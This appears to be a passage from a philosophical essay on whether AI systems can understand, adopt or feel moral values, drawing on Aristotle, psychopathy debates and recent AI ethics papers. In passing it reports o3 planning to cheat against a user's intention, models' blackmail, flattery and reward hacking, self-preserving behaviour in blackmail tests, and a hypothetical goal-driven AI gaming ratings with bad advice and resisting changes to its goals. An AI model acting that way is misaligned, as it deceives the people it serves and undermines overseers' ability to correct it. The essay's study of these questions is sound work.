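Aristotle adds that practical wisdom takes experience, which the young don't have. He says that young people who take up philosophy or physics similarly have no conviction about the first principles, but "merely use the proper language".

### An argument that understanding requires being moved

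The view that nobody can fully understand a value and be unmoved by it needs an argument. One version goes like this:

1. To understand a value fully, one has to grasp everything essential to it.
2. It is essential to a value that it gives people reasons to act.
3. To grasp that something is a reason to act, one has to treat it as a reason when deciding what to do.
4. Anyone who treats something as a reason is at least a little moved by it.
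5. So anyone who fully understands a value is at least a little moved by it.

Dishaw supports the second and third premises with an example. A hedge fund manager is considering buying the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need, and raising the price. He knows that this would be wrong, and why: he couldn't justify it to the people who could no longer afford the medicine. He can explain this in his own words and apply it to similar cases, so he seems to have all six of Hills's abilities. But he gives the wrongness no weight, thinks he should do whatever makes the most money, and raises the price.

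Dishaw says this manager lacks moral understanding, because he doesn't see what follows from the fact that raising the price is wrong. A simpler example is a nutritionist who can explain in detail how undercooked chicken made his partner ill, but doesn't treat her illness as a reason to look after her.

One objection is that the manager understands perfectly well but doesn't care. Dishaw answers it by imagining a second manager, who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price but raises it anyway. Perhaps he can't resist the money, or he is going through a terrible break-up and wants to do whatever he thinks he shouldn't.

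| | Knows why raising the price is wrong | Concludes that he shouldn't do it | Does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second manager's only fault is in his motivation. The first also fails to draw a conclusion he should draw, which is a failure of thought.

The second manager is a problem for the fourth premise, because he treats the wrongness as a reason and still isn't moved to do the right thing. According to Dishaw, who disagrees with them, Callahan and Howard take cases like the first manager's to show that understanding has a motivational component. They could reply that the second manager must have felt some reluctance. That is plausible if he is greedy, but less so if he is self-destructive, since he would then be drawn to the act because he knows it is wrong.

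The first premise is a strong claim. Dishaw points out that we can understand why something is so without grasping its whole nature. If Zoe became an ophthalmologist because the job pays well and helps people, Alice can understand why she did it without knowing that ophthalmologists are doctors. Similarly, the first manager understands why raising the price is wrong, though he has missed something important about wrongness. Limiting the premise to *full* understanding makes it safer, but by that standard few people fully understand anything.

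The third premise also leaves open whose decision it is. A meat-eater choosing a restaurant for a vegetarian friend treats her principles as reasons when he works out what she should eat, but not when he orders his own dinner. An AI medical assistant is often in his position, since the patient decides whether to take ibuprofen. The assistant could give the patient's health the right weight in its advice without having any goal of its own.

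For Dishaw, understanding how a consideration bears on what to do means at least being aware of the consideration, regarding it as important and being disposed to use it well in deliberation. He doesn't require any particular feeling. An examiner can look for this disposition by giving a system a decision to make as well as asking for its moral opinion. She should also ask what it thinks it *should* do. When o3 planned to cheat and then said that the plan went against the user's intention, it might have resembled either manager. METR couldn't determine which from its question, because both managers would admit that the people affected objected.

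### The psychopath

Philosophers often discuss psychopaths as real people who resemble the first manager. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) describes them as generally no less intelligent than other people. They can discuss moral arguments and report what others think is right or wrong, but they show no real remorse and little sympathy. She cites the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that they don't respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and so aren't full moral agents.

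Semler points to two other explanations. Psychopaths may understand morality and choose to ignore it, which would make them bad moral agents rather than defective ones. Or they may have a more general difficulty governing themselves by reasons. If so, a psychopath who ignores someone else's pain might be just as careless about his own future, and a lack of sympathy wouldn't fully explain his behaviour.

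The comparison with autism doesn't settle whether moral agency requires empathy, because two arguments that use it describe autistic people in incompatible ways. Kennett argued that empathy isn't necessary, because autistic people lack it and can still deliberate about morality. But as Semler explains, Aaltola distinguishes representing what other people feel from sharing it. On the account of autism she relies on, autistic people have difficulty representing other people's feelings but not sharing them, while psychopaths have the opposite difficulty. She concludes that moral agency requires sharing feelings.

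Using psychopaths to decide whether understanding a value requires caring about it also risks circularity. Suppose a psychopath correctly explains why an assault was wrong but gives this no weight in deciding what to do next. We can't say whether he understands without first deciding whether understanding includes giving it weight, which is the question the case was supposed to help us answer. Psychopaths do show that someone can be intelligent and talk fluently about morality without concern for others, and people worry that the same could be true of AI.

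### The genie that knows

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which Véliz quotes, says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. In his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care", the writer Rob Bensinger applied a similar idea to understanding. He agreed with those who argued that an AI system clever enough to be dangerous might also be clever enough to work out what its makers meant, but he denied that it would therefore do what they meant. What a system does with its knowledge depends on its goals. An assistant whose only goal was high ratings could use a perfect understanding of patients' needs to work out which bad advice they wouldn't notice.

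He also worried that the makers would have to give the system its goals before it was intelligent enough to understand them, and that by the time it understood them, it might have no reason to let anyone change them.

In Aristotle's terms, the genie is clever but not practically wise. Someone who accepted the argument from reasons would say that it doesn't *fully* understand what people want, since it gives their interests no weight. But it can still harm them by predicting what they want and how they will react, just as a trickster can take someone's savings without fully understanding honesty.

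In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett started a long exchange on the forum LessWrong by arguing that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people could. He said that earlier writers on AI risk had expected it to be very hard to specify a function that ranks outcomes as people would, and that developers could now get something close to one by asking the model. He didn't claim that these writers had expected an advanced AI to fail to understand human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of them, replied that the hard part had always been getting human values into a system's goals, as opposed to its knowledge.

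Barnett's evidence seems to show that one part of the problem is easier than it might have been. Developers can use a model's judgments to train that model or others, as Anthropic did when it had Claude rewrite its advice to fit the constitution. But this doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because a model trained on another model's judgments might learn to aim at a good grade. GPT-4's answers about which outcomes are good also don't show which outcomes it would bring about, so they are evidence that it can judge, in Aristotle's terms, but not that it can command.

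In Bensinger's argument, the genie's makers had to choose its goals before it could understand what they said. Language models weaken this point about timing, because pretraining comes before reward training. Developers can refer to honesty or a patient's comfort while they are still shaping what the model does, and the model will have some idea of what they mean.

### Whether caring needs feeling

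In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought people make sense of even ordinary stories partly because they care how their own lives go.

The claim that a computer doesn't care about anything could mean that its choices don't favor any outcome over another, or that it doesn't feel anything. The first is false of a chess program, which will give up a pawn to save its queen. The second may well be true. Véliz argues that a system that feels nothing can't really value anything, whatever it does.

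She imagines *moral zombies*, beings that behave just like moral people but have no experiences. If someone asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, the zombie moves. But it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason she gave. Her argument, in brief, is:

1. To act for a moral reason, one has to value what is at stake.
2. A being that feels nothing can't value anything.
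3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms can't act for moral reasons.

She says an algorithm's values are at most items on a list with numerical weights. She doesn't think people need to have felt every kind of pain to sympathise with others. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what pain is like.

Véliz supports this partly with outdated claims about algorithms. She says that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that algorithms can't assess the purposes people build them for. Current language models often change their answers when a user gives them a good reason, and they refuse some tasks on moral grounds. She could reply that this is just an elaborate way of following instructions, but then her argument would depend almost entirely on the second premise.

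She defends that premise by appealing to David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move us to act morally without feelings. Semler replies that many philosophers who follow Hume now define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce actions. Suppose Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard. She needn't feel anything in particular for that desire to explain why she reaches for one. A system without feelings might likewise want others to be well. It might even have more desires for others than for itself, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own.

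Semler also argues that if moral motivation required feelings, people would always act to make themselves feel better, which most philosophers deny. This doesn't follow. A father who runs into the road after his child is moved by fear, but he is trying to save the child, not to calm himself. Véliz can say that the father's fear is part of caring about the child without saying that he acts to get rid of it.

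The disagreement about pain seems more important. Semler thinks a system could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this would be enough for the system to know its obligations. She says people can see that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without being able to imagine what the octopus feels.

But everyone who worries about octopuses has been in pain, so this example can't show that someone who had never felt anything would see the point. Semler acknowledges that the people in her examples are conscious, but she asks her opponents to explain why a little experience of pain should help anyone understand the rest of morality. A person can't learn what depression is like from ordinary sadness, for instance.

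One answer is that what pain feels like helps explain why it matters at all. A smoker may want a cigarette as badly as the dying patient wants relief, but a doctor doesn't treat the two desires as equally good reasons. Part of the difference is what the dying patient's pain feels like. A system without feelings could learn from people that severe pain is bad in itself, and could reason very well from there. But it would always rely on testimony for this one point, like Eleanor, who knows that farming is cruel because Mary told her. That is a gap in its understanding, though it might make little difference to its advice.

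### Emotion, character and ownership

Language models have internal states that do some of what emotions do. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) discusses experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Altering these representations changed the model's rates of blackmail, flattery and reward hacking. Zare accepts that the model has emotions in a limited, functional sense, but points out that this doesn't show that it feels anything. A model trained on human writing might represent fear only because that helps it predict what frightened people say.

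Zare is more interested in character, meaning a stable set of emotional dispositions. In Aristotle's ethics a virtuous person and a merely self-controlled one may do the same thing, but the self-controlled person has to overcome a wish to do otherwise. Zare argues that a system needs three things to have a character:

- **Stakes of its own.** Something has to affect whether the system can keep going. A low battery limits what a robot can do, whereas a sentence in a prompt about a low battery can be followed by one that contradicts it.
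- **Continuity.** Past events have to change how the system evaluates things, and not just sit in a log for it to look up.
- **A model of itself.** This has to connect the system's history with lasting values. Another study found that the values language models express become less stable as conversations get longer.

The first condition seems stricter than caring about somebody else requires. Baker notes that for Aristotle, medicine exists for the patient's sake and benefits the doctor only incidentally. A nurse may need a stake in her own life to feel fear, but it is less clear why she needs one to want her patients to be comfortable. Giving an AI system a stake in its own survival could also give it a motive to do what some models did in the blackmail tests. Zare agrees that a self-preserving system could be dangerous, and that a vicious character can be as stable as a virtuous one.

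Zare also makes a useful distinction between a situation and the agent's estimate of it. In simplified notation,

$$a=\pi(x,\hat{c})$$

where $a$ is the action, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $x$ is its internal state and $\hat{c}$ is its estimate of the situation $c$. Two medical assistants might have the same policy and give the dying patient different advice, because only one of them realised from the notes that the patient was dying. The other assistant's mistake would look like indifference to the patient's comfort. An examiner could check by stating the prognosis outright and asking again.

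Zare proposes testing whether a disposition is stable by pushing a model's internal state off course for some time, stopping, and seeing whether it recovers without a reminder. Researchers should run the same test on a model that behaves equally well only because its prompt tells it to. If both recover in the same way, the test hasn't distinguished them.

Even a stable disposition might belong more to the designer than to the system. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, suggests that an AI system has its own ethics if it can work out moral principles for itself, intends to act on them and revises them when they conflict. These conditions don't mention consciousness. Lu thinks that current language models fail them, mainly because they predict the next token and follow values that their developers imposed. Like Sambrotta, Lu infers too much from how the models were trained. Parents also impose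 values on their children, and we don't usually conclude that those values can never become the children's own.

Lu compares two game-playing programs, Deep Blue and AlphaGo. When Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people attributed its success to brute-force search and rules its designers had supplied. AlphaGo, which learned to play the board game Go, found new strategies that professional players began to study, and people were more willing to credit it with insight. The comparison illustrates understanding well, but it is less useful for judging whether a system's values are its own. AlphaGo had something like a craft because it found its own ways of winning, but its designers decided that it should try to win, and it had no way to ask whether winning was worthwhile.

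In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) discuss the larger question of what makes someone a person. They use John Rawls's view that persons have two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. They argue that neither power requires feeling, but that no current system has them and developers would probably have to build them deliberately. Both powers belong to someone over a whole life. A model that ran for only a few minutes could perhaps feel something, but it is much less clear that it could have a conception of the good.

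### Three separate verdicts

A system can understand why a value matters without caring about it. The first manager can explain the value but doesn't fully understand it, because he can't see how it bears on what to do. A system can see this on a patient's behalf, as the vegetarian's friend does for the vegetarian, and nothing in Dishaw's argument requires the system to want what the patient wants. If it has never felt anything, it will have to trust people's accounts of what is bad about pain.

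A system has *adopted* a value if it gives that value weight in its own choices, even when it could gain something else by ignoring it. Suppose the hospital rates its assistant by patient satisfaction, and a patient with kidney disease will give it one star unless it approves of ibuprofen. An assistant that had adopted the patient's health as a goal would accept the one star. It would also have to keep making such choices over time, with other patients and other ratings. Adopting a value doesn't seem to require feeling, unless Véliz is right that nothing can be valued without it. But she hasn't ruled out desires that consist in what they make a system do.

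If *feeling the pull* of a value means having an experience, only a conscious system can do it. Neither good advice nor a representation of compassion inside a system would establish that it was conscious. A hospital could reasonably use an assistant without knowing whether it is conscious, but a dying patient might still ask for a nurse, wanting someone who feels compassion rather than someone with more medical knowledge.
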